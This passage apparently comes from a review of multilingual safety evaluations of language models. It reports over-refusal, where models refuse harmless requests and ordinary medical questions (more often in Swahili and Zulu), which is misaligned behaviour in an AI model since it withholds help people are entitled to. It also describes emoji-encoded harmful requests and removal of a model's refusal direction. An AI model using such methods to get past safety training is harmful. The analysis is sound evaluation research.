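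The LASA test closest to code words replaces some of the text with emoji. When the emoji closely matched the meaning of the original request, LASA lowered the unsafe rate from 29% to 3%. When they only hinted at it, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. ORPO, another form of ordinary preference training, did at least as well without using the shared layer, with rates of 3% and 4%. LASA's advantage in Swahili therefore didn't carry over to meanings hidden in emoji.

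Even the 11% is uncertain. The paper gives one reply to an indirect emoji prompt as an example of an unsafe answer, but then describes the reply as safe and explains that the model mistook the request for a harmless question about risk. If the judge counted other misunderstandings as unsafe, the true rate would be lower.

Researchers could test whether LASA works on verse by running its classifier on matched harmful and harmless requests, each written in both prose and verse. Without such a test, LASA's results support claims about explicit requests in different languages, but not about every way of expressing a harmful aim.

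### Why fewer unsafe answers may not mean better judgement

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests in Bengali and 96 of 100 harmless ones. Its developer adds refusal training, and the model then gives these results:

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 5 | 95 |
| 100 harmless requests | 12 | 88 |

The unsafe-response rate has fallen from 40% to 5%, but the model also answers only one-eighth as many harmless requests as before. A paper that printed only the first row would make this result look excellent. The model could have achieved it by refusing seven out of every eight requests it used to answer, regardless of whether they were harmful. If training had improved its judgement, it would still answer close to 96 of the harmless requests.

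The harmless requests should include some that resemble harmful ones. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of such requests by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones. They give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. A high refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. For example, one model in IndicSafe refused most harmless prompts in Punjabi. The correlation doesn't prove that safer models must be less helpful, though. Newer models in the study generally refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors, and all 32 are now old.

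### Does safety training cost some languages more?

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares two versions of the same model within each language, the released model and one with the refusal direction removed. Comparing a model's answers in Thai and English can't isolate how much safety training worsens its answers, because the model may give poor answers in Thai if it knows less Thai.

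They translated 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had GPT-5 mini choose the more helpful of the two versions' answers. For each language $L$, they define

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the altered version is preferred} \mid L).$$

A score of 50% means that the judge has no overall preference. These are the averages in per cent, with differences calculated before rounding:

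| Model | English | Five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

The paper concludes that safety consistently reduces helpfulness more for people who write in languages other than English. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no average difference and Qwen3 shows the opposite. Even for Gemma and Qwen2.5, the scores are below 50%, which means the judge preferred the released versions to the altered ones both in English and in the other languages, though by a smaller margin outside English.

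Counting refusals would miss some of the difference. On one set of 100 requests, Gemma refused 15% in English and 11% in Korean, yet the altered version scored 21.0% in English and 38.2% in Korean. When neither version refused, the judge's most common reason for its choice was that one answer was more practical or more comprehensive. A Korean speaker might therefore get an answer to a sensitive question, but with less useful detail than the model could have given.

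The method's main weakness is that removing the refusal direction doesn't recreate the model as it was before safety training and may leave some protection in place. On MultiJail's English requests, the altered Gemma gave unsafe answers 83.8% of the time, but the altered Llama did so only 30.5% of the time. Llama's scores near 50% may partly come from comparing two fairly cautious versions of the model.

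Removing the direction can also change how a model answers ordinary questions, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with harmless instructions. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 for Qwen2.5 but was still 6.2 points for Gemma, so about a third of Gemma's original gap may have little to do with safety. The judge might also favour longer answers. When the team compared only answers of similar length, the original gaps narrowed to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

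In another check, they trained two copies of a Qwen3 8B base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, rather than removing anything from a finished model. Both copies learned from the same multilingual instructions, mixed with English safety examples for one and more ordinary instructions for the other. The copy without safety training scored 57.9% in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages, so the cost was highest in English, as it was for the released Qwen3 32B. This supports the method for Qwen3, but they didn't repeat the check on Gemma or Qwen2.5, the models behind the paper's main conclusion.

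They suggest that the downside is smaller for Qwen3 outside English because its safeguards often don't activate there. The evidence for this is weak, because the released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of MultiJail's requests in both English and Thai, 3.5% in Chinese and at most 10.2% in any of the five languages.

### Refusals of ordinary medical questions

Requests that sound dangerous are useful for finding over-refusal, but most people rarely make them. *HealMed* (2026) measures how often models refuse ordinary medical questions. Medical experts reviewed translations of English questions into eight languages, and the researchers collected 400 open-ended answers per language from each of four commercial models. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

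GPT-4o refused 16 times in 3,600 answers (0.44%), with six refusals in Swahili (1.50% of answers in that language), eight in Zulu (2.00%) and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused twice (0.06%), neither time in Swahili or Zulu. These counts are small, but 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

The newer model's lower rate is encouraging, but the test can't show which change in training or company policy caused it. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean the answers were good. In a separate comparison of ten models, *HealMed* reports that an automated judge scored 10.3% of English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% of Swahili answers and 59.7% of Zulu answers. The judge often found mistakes in medical terminology and fluency, which may come from weak language ability rather than safety training. GPT-5.4 avoided most of this decline,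 averaging 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, but all eight open-weight and specialist medical models did worse in those three languages.
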